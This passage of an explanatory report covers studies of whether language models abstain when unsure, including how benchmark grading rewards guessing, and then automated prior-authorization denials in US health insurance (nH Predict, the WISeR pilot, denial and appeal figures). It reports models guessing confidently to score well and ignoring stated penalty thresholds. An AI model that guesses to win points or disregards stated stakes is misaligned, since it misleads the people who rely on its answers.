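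Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, discourage it. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing always beats abstaining. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reviews ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine grade this way, while the tenth may give partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

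The proposed remedy is to state a threshold t in the question and charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then beats abstaining when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which gives p > t

With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives two, which the later version corrects.) A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. This is the same cost-based threshold an insurer would use, expressed in exam points.

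Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how grading affects the case for a simple safeguard, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. They applied it to four leading models on 4,326 factual questions. The safeguard reduced errors but also lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a confidence threshold of 50% and a wrong answer lost a point, the safeguard raised the same model's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

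This shows that ordinary grading gives developers a reason to prefer models that guess, but not how much of the guessing in current models it explains. Stating the penalty did not solve the problem. The four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the safeguard, all of them lost so many points at penalties of three and nine that they would have scored higher by never answering.

### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

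Developers can also change the reward during training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward for answering "I don't know". A moderate reward substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. If the reward is so large that abstaining scores higher than most attempts, the model can learn to abstain every time.

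Another approach has the model give a confidence c with each answer and subtracts the Brier penalty from its reward, which becomes y − (c − y)². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

p × (1 − c)² + (1 − p) × c²

The expected penalty is smallest when the model's stated confidence, c, equals the probability that its answer is right, p. A model whose answers are right 78% of the time therefore does best by stating 78% confidence, and exaggerating lowers its expected reward. When c = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the bonus for being right, it could get a perfect score by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

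Even when a reward has the right optimum, training can fail to reach it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried a more direct method, training a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, to state confidence figures that matched estimates of its accuracy. In two of three runs, the trained model stated 29% confidence for about 99% of its answers. Its calibration improved because 29% was closer to its real accuracy than the near-certainty it had expressed before, but the figure could no longer be used to tell good answers from bad. The method worked better on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, but Moon ran it only once on that model.

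### Do models act on their confidence?

An organisation can use ordinary software to compare a model's confidence with a threshold, or tell the model what is at stake and let it decide when to abstain. Four studies in 2026 tested how well models make that decision.

In January, Wang and colleagues gave ten models questions from three benchmarks, with one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and a stated penalty of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models answered almost everything at every penalty, and instructing them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

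The researchers themselves then applied the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence. This raised every model's average score on the HLE questions when the penalty was 10 or more. GPT-5-nano, for example, rose from −0.688 to −0.004 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have useful information about their own uncertainty and fail to act on it. The HLE results support only part of this conclusion. A model that abstained from every question would have scored zero, and none of the ten models reached zero even with the threshold applied. Much of the improvement may have come from answering fewer questions.

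Kumaran and colleagues reported in March that models use their confidence to decide whether to answer. They recorded four models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, mainly where its earlier confidence had been low. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as question difficulty did. At around 77% confidence, the model was as likely to abstain as to answer. Although it abstained on more than half of the questions, its accuracy on the rest rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

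Researchers tested whether confidence causes abstention by altering it inside Google's Gemma 3 27B, a model whose internal activity they could access. Using a method called activation steering, they averaged that activity separately over 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted the difference while the model worked on 500 other questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence.

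This is good evidence of a causal link, but the researchers defined high confidence as a wide gap between the model's best answer and the abstain option, so their intervention may have partly acted directly on the model's tendency to abstain. They attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving between the answers and the abstain option, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

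They also told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a given threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but when it was 80% confident, it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%, even though the instruction was to answer.

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (April 2026) tried to improve abstention by changing only the prompt. They asked the model for a confidence figure, told it the payoffs (+1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know") and gave it five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. After each abstention, they asked for a best guess, which showed whether the model had withheld a right answer or a wrong one.

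On PopQA, a benchmark that includes many obscure facts, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini answered 97% of questions under an ordinary prompt and got 53% of those answers wrong. Under the I-CALM prompt, it answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong. It withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right. When the request for a confidence figure was removed, the model answered only 25% of questions, withholding more correct answers as well as more wrong ones.

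GPT-5 mini did not follow the announced payoffs closely. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1, and abstaining earned 0.4, so the model should have answered only when its chance of being right was above 70%. If it had followed that rule with accurate confidence figures, fewer than 30% of its answers would have been wrong. In a separate test with extreme payoffs, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 should have raised the threshold to 99.4%, but the error rate among its answers went from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points reduced the error rate to 28.5%, although the model should never have answered with that reward, since a correct answer earned only 1 point.

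Zong and colleagues also compared I-CALM, their prompt, with a method that ranks answers by stated confidence and releases the same number of answers. I-CALM was on average 28.7% better at making the model abstain on questions it would get wrong. Most of that average improvement came from Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. On GPT-5 mini, the ranking method did slightly better, with 32% of released answers wrong compared with 36% for I-CALM.

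In November, Moon tested 12 versions of small open models on questions that stated the threshold directly. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

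Some decisions were inconsistent with any fixed level of confidence. A model that declines a question at a 50% threshold should also decline it at 90%, but one version broke this rule on 40% of questions. Even when Moon told the models the probability that their answer was right, they averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Two larger open models scored higher on this test, at 0.46 and 0.31, but still barely changed how often they abstained on their own answers.

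Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to abstain according to thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered fewer questions at an untrained 30% threshold than at 50%, when it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds corrected this. The instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" largely undid the learned caution in both versions. At a 75% threshold, it raised the share of questions the first version answered from 1% to over 90%. An insurer that edits a prompt to shorten its letters could have the same problem, and would not notice unless it tested abstention again.

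### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from researchers asking different questions. Kumaran and colleagues showed that a model tends to withhold the answers it is least confident about, while Wang and colleagues showed that changing the penalty hardly changes how many answers it withholds. A model with a built-in confidence threshold that doesn't change with the stated penalty would produce both results.

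That does not explain why GPT-4o adjusted to a stated threshold when Moon's models did not. Kumaran and colleagues and Moon both gave the threshold as a percentage, while the models in the January study had the harder task of working it out from a penalty. Size may matter, since Moon's models were small and the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because the January study found little response in models much larger than Moon's.

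The choice of prompts and models probably contributes too. Kumaran and colleagues left Llama 3.1 70B out of their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. When their standard prompt produced few abstentions in Gemma, they tried 20 rewordings and used the one with the highest abstention rate at a threshold of 100%. These choices are reasonable for studying how abstention works once it occurs, but they make the results a weaker guide to what a model will do with whatever prompt an insurer writes. Nobody has varied the wording, the model and the way of stating the threshold in a single experiment, so the cause remains unclear.

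Moon suggests that whether abstaining earns a reward matters more to a model than how large the reward is. This fits the strong effect of simply offering the option to abstain, and the weak effect of penalties in both *I-CALM* and the January study. The organisation can therefore make a model more cautious in general, but cannot reliably make it require 95% confidence before denying care and 75% before approving it.

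The safer course is to have the model report its confidence and let separate software apply the threshold. Raising the threshold then never increases the number of answers. In Moon's experiment, which used corrected P(True) figures, a threshold of 50% let through 46% of answers, 75% let through 17%, and 90% let through 4%. But the answers are only as reliable as the correction, which needs cases with known outcomes. All four studies used models that are either small or older than the leading ones of late 2026, so newer models may follow stated thresholds better. An organisation would need to test whether its own model does.

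### How often leading models guess

Models also differ widely in how readily they guess. *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the independent AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 factual questions in six fields, which an AI agent generated from academic and industry sources. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

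*Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figures show how far models can differ, but they don't show how the newest models behave because both of these date from 2025.

A model's hallucination rate is the percentage of the questions it fails to answer correctly that it answers wrongly instead of declining. A model with a high rate can still be right in most of the answers it gives. Suppose one model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 88%. It answers 88 of the remaining 100 wrongly and declines 12, so 88 of its 988 answers are wrong, or 9%. Another model answers only 300 correctly and has a rate of 48%. It answers 336 of the remaining 700 wrongly, so 336 of its 636 answers are wrong, or 53%. The second model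 is better at declining when it lacks the answer, but the answers it does give are less reliable. An insurer choosing a model needs to know both its hallucination rate and its accuracy.

The benchmark tests only recall of facts. A benefits chatbot that can consult the rulebook might guess less often, or it might guess in other ways, such as applying the wrong rule with full confidence.

### From exam questions to claims

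The evidence on confidence comes almost entirely from questions with one known answer, which Wang and colleagues and Zong and colleagues both list as a limitation. Some guidance questions are also of this kind. Zong and colleagues open with an injured person who needs to know how long they have to file for damages. The rules contain the answer, so an agency can write many such questions, check a chatbot's replies and measure its calibration before anyone relies on it. The existing evidence is most informative for these questions, although errors have different consequences outside a test, since a person given the wrong deadline may discover the mistake only after the correct deadline has passed.

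Medical necessity is harder, because competent reviewers disagree about it. Suppose two nurses review the same requests and agree on 85% of them. On the other 15%, any yes-or-no answer matches only one nurse, so even a perfect model can match a randomly chosen nurse on at most 92.5% of requests. If the model gives 97% confidence on every request, nobody can confirm that figure by comparing its answers with one nurse's opinions. The insurer first has to decide what the confidence refers to, such as whether a panel of reviewers would agree or whether the decision would be upheld on appeal.

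The standard used to check a model's confidence matters particularly when the model learns from an insurer's past decisions. Its 95% confidence in a denial may accurately predict what the insurer's staff would have decided. If they habitually misapplied a rule, the model will predict their decisions well but be wrong about whether the patient's claim should be paid.

Data on outcomes are also incomplete. Of every 100 denials of requests like Joan's, patients or their doctors appealed about 31, and insurers reversed about 13. Suppose a model had made all 100 denials at 90% confidence. If the insurer counts every unappealed denial as correct, the model appears to be right 87% of the time and almost perfectly calibrated. If the insurer counts only the appealed denials, the model appears to be right 57% of the time and badly overconfident. The true figure could lie outside that range, because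 nobody reviewed the other 69. Loan repayment is a clearer outcome, but the lender may wait years to observe it and never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

A correction, like a conformal guarantee, can fail when the cases change. Moon derived a correction for the models' P(True) figures from one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, and applied it to another, PopQA. At a threshold of 75%, the system answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if it had answered none. A correction derived from PopQA and applied to TriviaQA was too cautious. Both sets consist of short factual questions, so they are probably more alike than benefit claims before and after a rule change.

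An organisation therefore has to measure calibration on its own recent claims, including some that nobody appealed. If 95% of a model's answers are correct overall, a random sample of about 460 independently reviewed cases will usually estimate that rate to within two percentage points. But the organisation needs a sample of similar size for each kind of claim it wants to check to that precision, and it may not have 460 recent cases from self-employed applicants in a small state.

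## Automated denials and delays in health insurance

Insurers seldom publish how often their software is right, so outsiders have to judge automated decisions in health insurance mainly from denial rates, appeal results, waiting times and what companies disclose in court.

### From request to appeal

For Joan's rehabilitation, the hospital sends the insurer codes for her diagnosis and the care she needs, along with her doctor's notes. Software checks whether her plan covers her and whether the service needs approval, then compares the notes with the insurer's medical criteria. If everything matches, the insurer may approve the request at once, without a clinician seeing it. If something is missing or doubtful, the case goes to a nurse or therapist, who can approve the request or pass it to a doctor, who approves or denies it.

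At naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that does these reviews for several insurers, about 460 coordinators work on prior authorization and another 1,500 on patients already in a facility, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). These nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals can approve care, but only the company's 122 or so medical directors, all doctors, can deny it. Some state laws now require a clinician's decision, but software can still influence denials by selecting the cases that reach a doctor.

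If the insurer refuses, Joan or her hospital can appeal to the insurer. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Plans on the federal marketplace and Medicaid plans run by private insurers have no such automatic step.

The federal limit of 72 hours for urgent requests already applied in all three markets in 2025, but insurers then had 14 or 15 days for ordinary ones. Undark (2026) reports that the new seven-day limit covers most public-sector health plans. Insurers have also pledged to give more approvals in real time by 2027, but this does little for people whose requests the software cannot approve.

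Mello and colleagues (2026), writing in the journal *Health Affairs*, see a real opportunity to cut paperwork and delay with AI, but warn that reviewers may defer to its suggestions without understanding them and that automation can magnify existing flaws in the review process.

In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's PxDx system compared the diagnosis on a bill with the procedures Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed off on rejecting the mismatches in batches. Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it ran after treatment, so it did not prevent anyone from getting care. Patients sued, and in 2025 a federal judge in California let part of their case proceed. The new federal deadlines apply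 to requests made before treatment, so they would not affect a system like PxDx.

### nH Predict

The most closely watched lawsuit over an insurer's algorithm concerns nH Predict, which naviHealth uses for patients in skilled nursing facilities. The tool uses the records of similar past patients to estimate how long a patient will stay, how much therapy she will get, how much function she may regain, where she will probably go next and how likely she is to return to hospital. UnitedHealth describes it as a planning aid. For example, if the forecast was 20 days, a patient's coordinator could arrange home care and order safety equipment before she left.

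Coordinators also use the forecast to help set the date of the next coverage review. On that date they collect records from the facility, then either extend the stay or refer the case to a doctor. UnitedHealth Group says that coordinators use their own clinical judgement to set the schedule, and that doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. Even on this account, the forecast helps determine when a patient's coverage is reviewed.

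In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a class action they began in November 2023, the families of two deceased members allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement to end coverage early. Former employees had told the health news site STAT that managers expected them to keep stays within 1% of the tool's prediction, or about five hours for a 20-day forecast.

If managers enforced such a target, they treated a forecast as a limit. If the median stay for patients like Joan is 20 days, half of those patients stayed longer. Under Medicare's rules, coverage depends on whether Joan herself still needs daily skilled care. The practice could also distort later forecasts. When an insurer ends a stay on day 20, the records look as if the patient was ready to leave, so a model retrained on them would predict fewer long stays.

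In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. Claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents promise that clinical staff and physicians make the decisions. These claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, so the plaintiffs could establish a breach without proving that any denial was medically wrong, and UnitedHealth could defeat the claims even if its doctors were often mistaken.

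On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over far more records than it had offered. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports that these include documents analysing nH Predict, projected savings from buying naviHealth, and performance reviews and pay data for coordinators and medical directors. UnitedHealth must also identify the staff who took part in denying coverage to 300 potential class members. Some of the records date back to January 2017, before the company used nH Predict.

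The judge wanted those early records as a baseline. A Senate subcommittee had found in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealthcare started using the contractor and the algorithm together, the increase alone doesn't show which one caused it. Staff pay and training records from before and after the change might show this, but ArentFox Schiff expects the discovery material not to become public.

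The UnitedHealth lawsuit was still unresolved in late September 2026, when social media posts presented it as breaking news about an AI with a 90% error rate. Potter (2026) pointed out in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the story was nearly three years old. The 90% figure comes from the complaint, which treats the share of appealed denials that were reversed as an error rate. Figures from the insurers and the inspector general show how much that inference leaves out.

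### What insurers reported for 2025

The CMS rule that shortened the deadlines also made insurers publish yearly figures on their prior authorization decisions, starting with 2025. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) combines the figures from 14 large insurers, which exclude prescription drugs, and weights them by enrolment.

| | Medicare Advantage | Medicaid managed care | Federal marketplace |
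|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests denied | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| Urgent requests denied | 10% | 12% | 16% |
| Overturn rate, ordinary requests | 67% | 47% | 43% |
| Median response, ordinary requests | 1 day | 1 day | 0.9 days |
| Median response, urgent requests | 0.4 days | 0.8 days | 1 day |

Denial rates varied widely around the averages. In Medicare Advantage, Elevance denied 5% of ordinary requests and UnitedHealth denied 17%. Marketplace denial rates ranged from 3% to 25%. UnitedHealth's rate also differed by program, at 11% in Medicaid and 21% on the marketplace.

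An insurer with a low denial rate can deny as many requests as one with a high rate. Suppose one insurer requires approval for many services, receives 1,000 requests and denies 5% of them, while another with as many members receives 250 requests and denies 20%. Each denies 50 requests. KFF found a similar pattern in earlier Medicare Advantage data, where insurers that received more requests per member denied a smaller share. Exempting doctors with good records from prior authorization can raise an insurer's denial rate, because the remaining requests come from doctors whose requests are denied more often.

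Insurers have to publish percentages, but not the underlying counts. Readers can see that Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials, but not how many denials that was or how many people appealed. An insurer that reports overturning 0% might have rejected every appeal or received none.

The median response times are short, which KFF thinks is probably due in part to AI and electronic submission, but a short median can hide long delays. If software approves 60 of 100 requests within a day and the other 40 take ten days, the median is no more than a day. Joan's request, for an expensive service that insurers often refuse, is more likely than most to be among the 40. In a July 2025 KFF poll, 24% of insured adults said their insurer had delayed a service, treatment or medication in the previous two years. The typical answer in 2025 already came well within 14 days, so the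 new seven-day limit can help only people with unusually slow cases.

### What a 95% overturn rate proves

The inspector general's figures on skilled nursing facilities are easier to interpret because they concern one service and include the appeal rate. They cover requests made in June 2024 to 19 companies with 29.3 million members, about 86% of all Medicare Advantage members (PALTmed, 2026). The companies denied 12% of the requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of those denials, and the companies reversed 95% of the denials appealed.

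| Of 10,000 requests | |
|---|---|
| Approved at first | 8,800 |
| Denied | 1,200 |
| Denied and never appealed | 984 |
| Denied and appealed | 216 |
| Reversed on appeal | about 205 |
| Upheld on appeal | about 11 |

If each reversal marks an error, at least 205 of the 1,200 denials were wrong, or 17%. If the 95% reversal rate also held for the 984 unappealed denials, the total would be about 1,140. That estimate assumes that patients with weak cases are as likely to appeal as those with strong ones.

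Suppose instead that 480 of the 1,200 denials, or 40%, were wrong. Suppose also that patients appealed 205 of those and won every time, but appealed only 11 of the 720 correct denials and lost every time. The insurers would again have received 216 appeals and reversed 95% of the appealed denials. An error rate of 40% therefore fits the published figures as well as one of 95% does. If all 984 unappealed denials were wrong, along with the 205 reversed on appeal, the error rate would be 99%.

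We also can't assume that unappealed denials are mostly sound. A stroke patient with confused speech and no family nearby may have an excellent case but nobody to make it. Whether people appeal depends on their confidence in their case, their energy and the help they have, and only confidence has much to do with whether the denial was right.

Some reversals may not mean that the first decision was wrong. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, complained that the inspector general had left out the context of the denials, including missing documents, as Becker's reported in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. If the hospital forgot to send a therapist's assessment and supplied it on appeal, the insurer may have decided correctly both times on the papers it had. This is still a poor defence from the patient's point of view, because an insurer that lacks a document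 can defer the decision, state its grounds, and ask for the document. A denial makes the patient start an appeal to achieve the same thing.

Insurers may overturn their own denials to avoid independent review. This would fit the differences between markets, since Medicare Advantage has automatic outside review and the highest overturn rate. KFF reports that the HHS inspector general has suggested an explanation more favourable to insurers, that the prospect of outside review makes them consider appeals more carefully. But outside review cannot be the whole explanation, because every Medicare Advantage insurer faces it and their overturn rates still vary widely. The inspector general found rates from 14% to 86% for inpatient rehabilitation. Among the largest insurers in KFF's 2025 data, Kaiser Permanente reversed 40% of appealed denials and Centene more than 90%.

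Cost may also affect how often insurers reverse denials. The insurers reversed 95% of appealed denials for skilled nursing, 43% for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals. In traditional Medicare, the average payments for these stays in 2023 were $16,000, $24,000 and $43,000 respectively, according to federal advisory commission figures cited by KFF. The reversal rate fell as the average payment rose. However, three services are too few to establish a pattern, and the medical criteria for the costlier facilities may be harder to meet.

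At the top of the range, UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of appealed skilled nursing denials, according to Becker's. At that rate, the appeal hardly functions as a review. Whatever the reason for the reversals, a patient who was denied would almost certainly get the care by appealing and would usually not get it otherwise, so the first denial mainly separates patients who appeal from those who don't.

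Even successful appeals took time. Of the patients who appealed a skilled nursing denial, 17% waited ten days or more for a decision, according to the Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*. Medicare Advantage insurers receive a fixed monthly payment for each member regardless of how much care the member uses, so they have a financial reason to prefer cheaper settings. Insurers respond that post-acute care varies widely in cost and quality, and that prior authorization steers patients to suitable facilities.

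HHS OIG found that insurers and their contractors refused 40% of requests for people already living in a nursing home, compared with 11% for everybody else. Nursing home residents may have a weaker claim to skilled care because they already get help with daily living, or reviewers may be too quick to assume that they do. HHS OIG asked CMS to find out which explanation is right.

naviHealth processed half of all the skilled nursing requests. It denied 14% of them, while insurers that did their own reviews denied 11% and other contractors 9%. On appeal, insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials. These figures look like evidence against nH Predict, but UnitedHealth says that coordinators stopped using the tool for any part of prior authorization in May 2023, a year before the month the inspector general examined. It also says that naviHealth does not use it for inpatient rehabilitation,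 where naviHealth denied 68% of requests. If that is accurate, a contractor can produce high denial rates without this algorithm, and the explanation has to lie in its criteria, staff, incentives, other software or mix of patients. The *Lokken* plaintiffs are complaining about something else, the decision to end a stay that has already begun, and the June 2024 figures do not cover those decisions.

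The inspector general could not answer these questions because CMS does not regularly collect data identifying the service and contractor for each request. It recommended that CMS start doing so. Such data would show where denials and reversals are concentrated, but not how many unappealed denials were wrong.

### WISeR and the cost of asking first

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has long required advance approval for only a few services. In January 2026, CMS began a six-year pilot called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), which adds 13 more in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. These include steroid injections for back pain and, in some states, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. Six companies, mostly technology firms, review the requests, and CMS encourages them to use AI.

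Under the rules, doctors can either ask for approval first or treat the patient and have the company review the bill before Medicare pays, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. A doctor who treats first may never be paid, so a careful one will ask first. The patient then waits for an answer about treatment that Medicare previously covered without advance approval.

CMS gave the companies 72 hours to answer an ordinary request and two days for an urgent one. They often missed these deadlines in the first months. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records of the programme and published about 1,000 pages. According to one status report, a request had gone unanswered for 83 days.

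Much of the trouble was in sending decisions and had little to do with judging medical need. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies. On 6 February, Genzeon in New Jersey had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. On 27 February, CMS wrote to Zyter in Arizona that it had learned the company had sent no decision letters. Zyter replied that its problems were technical and "did not affect the clinical review process". That may be true, but a patient cannot schedule an injection until the decision arrives.

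Innovaccer, the Ohio company, warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, so it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. CMS had refused to postpone the start, and the company called automatic approval "the only path available". For patients, this was better than getting no answer, and Medicare lost only the savings it had hoped to make. But the approvals still had to reach doctors, and in March doctors in Ohio complained of long waits. One had waited more than six weeks for the tracking number that must accompany a claim.

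*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes the case of Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher who drives two and a half hours each way for spinal injections. In February, he learned on arrival that he needed approval. He had to return about a month later, so one injection took ten hours of driving. In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, 16 hospitals reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. CMS's own letters support the general complaint for the early months, though hospitals opposed to the extra paperwork have reason to stress the worst cases.

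### Denials under WISeR

Two of the companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix in Washington, denied more requests than it approved, putting its denial rate far above the 12% average in Medicare Advantage. The comparison is partly unfair to Virtix because CMS picked services with a history of fraud and overuse. But in March CMS also complained to Virtix that some of its decision letters had missing content or none at all, and that its pattern of denials cast doubt on whether it was keeping to the programme's guidance.

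After a WISeR denial, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and discuss the case with a reviewer as part of a resubmission. A count of denied requests therefore overstates how many patients ultimately went without approval. A patient loses little if a request is refused because an X-ray report is missing and succeeds the next day with the report attached. Three such refusals over six weeks amount to a series of badly explained deferrals. A high success rate among resubmissions would have the same weakness as a high overturn rate, because it would exclude requests that doctors gave up on after one refusal.

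Before treatment, resubmission is also the main remedy. The right of appeal applies to a denied claim for payment, so someone must provide the treatment first. The doctor must tell the patient in writing beforehand that Medicare is not expected to cover it. A patient who forgoes the treatment because they cannot risk the bill has no claim to appeal.

The first measurement of the pilot's effect on care came in October. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* summarises a study in *JAMA* by Hannah Neprash, Michael Barnett and colleagues. The researchers compared the six states with the rest of the country, using electronic health records from the two years before the launch and the six months after. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% relative to the trend elsewhere, and the other targeted services by about 20%. Services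 that CMS had planned to include but left out did not decline, which makes it unlikely that something else in those states caused the drop.

The drop in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, while the drop in the other services shrank from 21% to 18%. The researchers suggest that the companies fixed their early problems, that doctors learned what the reviewers wanted, or both. Either would mean that part of the initial drop came from friction rather than from findings that the care was unnecessary. Some of the missing injections may only have been postponed. The study does not show how much of the forgone care patients needed, so it supports neither CMS's claim to be cutting waste nor the critics' claim that patients lost necessary treatment.

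### How Medicare pays the reviewers

Medicare reimburses most of its claims contractors for the cost of their reviews. The WISeR companies instead earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not end in a paid claim, and they earn nothing for an approval. EFF puts the maximum share at 20%.

Suppose a procedure costs Medicare $1,000 and the company's share is 20%. If the company denies the request and the doctor drops it, the company earns $200. If the doctor resubmits and wins approval, the company earns nothing and has paid for another review, at perhaps $30. A company that looked only at these two outcomes would profit from denying a valid request whenever more than about 13% of doctors gave up:

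200 × g = 30 × (1 − g), so g = 30/230 ≈ 0.13

Here g is the share of doctors who do not resubmit. Under the same assumptions, requests from small practices with no staff to chase approvals would be the most profitable to refuse. This does not prove that any company has denied valid requests in order to profit. The calculation also omits the clinician time each denial requires.

CMS argues that other terms remove the incentive. A clinician must review every denial. The company bears the cost of unlimited resubmissions, gets paid only once per patient, and loses its payment if the patient wins an appeal. CMS audits decisions and lowers the pay of companies with poor quality scores. These terms discourage careless denials when the doctor persists, but much less when the doctor or patient gives up, because the company then has no further review to pay for and no appeal to lose.

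The quality penalty is also small. Low scores reduce payments by 5% to 10%, according to a CMS guide that EFF released. If additional denials raised a company's pay by 11%, they would roughly offset a 10% penalty. Expulsion from the programme is a stronger threat, but CMS can expel a company for a high rate of inaccurate decisions only if its audits catch the errors.

CMS also defends its choice of services, saying that some doctors exploit Medicare with costly skin substitutes and nerve stimulators that do not help patients. It says the pilot applies existing coverage rules and does not change them. CMS excluded emergency care and anything that would put patients at substantial risk if delayed. This is a sound way to limit the harm from delays, but it would weaken if CMS added cancer treatment, since waiting for chemotherapy could do far more harm than waiting for a knee operation. A June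 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists cancer treatment as a possible addition, along with air ambulances and MRI scans.

In early December 2026, the pilot was still running. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had concluded in May that WISeR in effect transfers some payment decisions to the companies and that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress first. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot, but that bill stalled. The temporary law funding the government was due to expire on 11 December, as Hanson notes, which would give opponents another chance to attach a ban.

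It remains unclear how much AI contributed to these problems. EFF asked CMS for tests of the software's accuracy and bias, but the records EFF lists so far are mostly contracts, applications, status reports and complaints. The documented failures are late portals, unsent letters and missing tracking numbers, and an accurate model would not have prevented them.

### Property insurance

Property insurance has some parallels, but the evidence is much weaker. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, a lawsuit filed in Illinois in 2022, Black homeowners allege that the insurer's automated fraud screening subjects their claims to more scrutiny than those of white homeowners. Their complaint relies partly on a survey of about 800 State Farm policyholders in the Midwest, in which Black respondents reported more paperwork and longer waits. A federal judge allowed part of the case to go ahead in 2023.

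The alleged harm resembles the delays in health insurance, because a homeowner with a leaking roof also suffers while the insurer asks for another document. But a survey of customers cannot show which claims the software flagged, or whether a human adjuster would have asked for the same document. The inspector general's figures on denials, appeals and reversals give a lower limit on errors for skilled nursing, but the case includes no comparable figures from which to calculate one.

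## Benefit systems that decided first and left people to disprove it

Benefit agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands demanded money back from people they had already paid, often accusing them of fraud. Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS were simple automation, in which a computer applied rules that people had written. The Dutch tax authority also used machine learning, in which software learns from past cases which features tend to go with errors.

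The three systems failed at different steps. Robodebt miscalculated people's income, MiDAS treated mismatched records as proof of dishonesty, and Dutch officials reclaimed a whole year's benefit over small mistakes.

### Robodebt and income averaging

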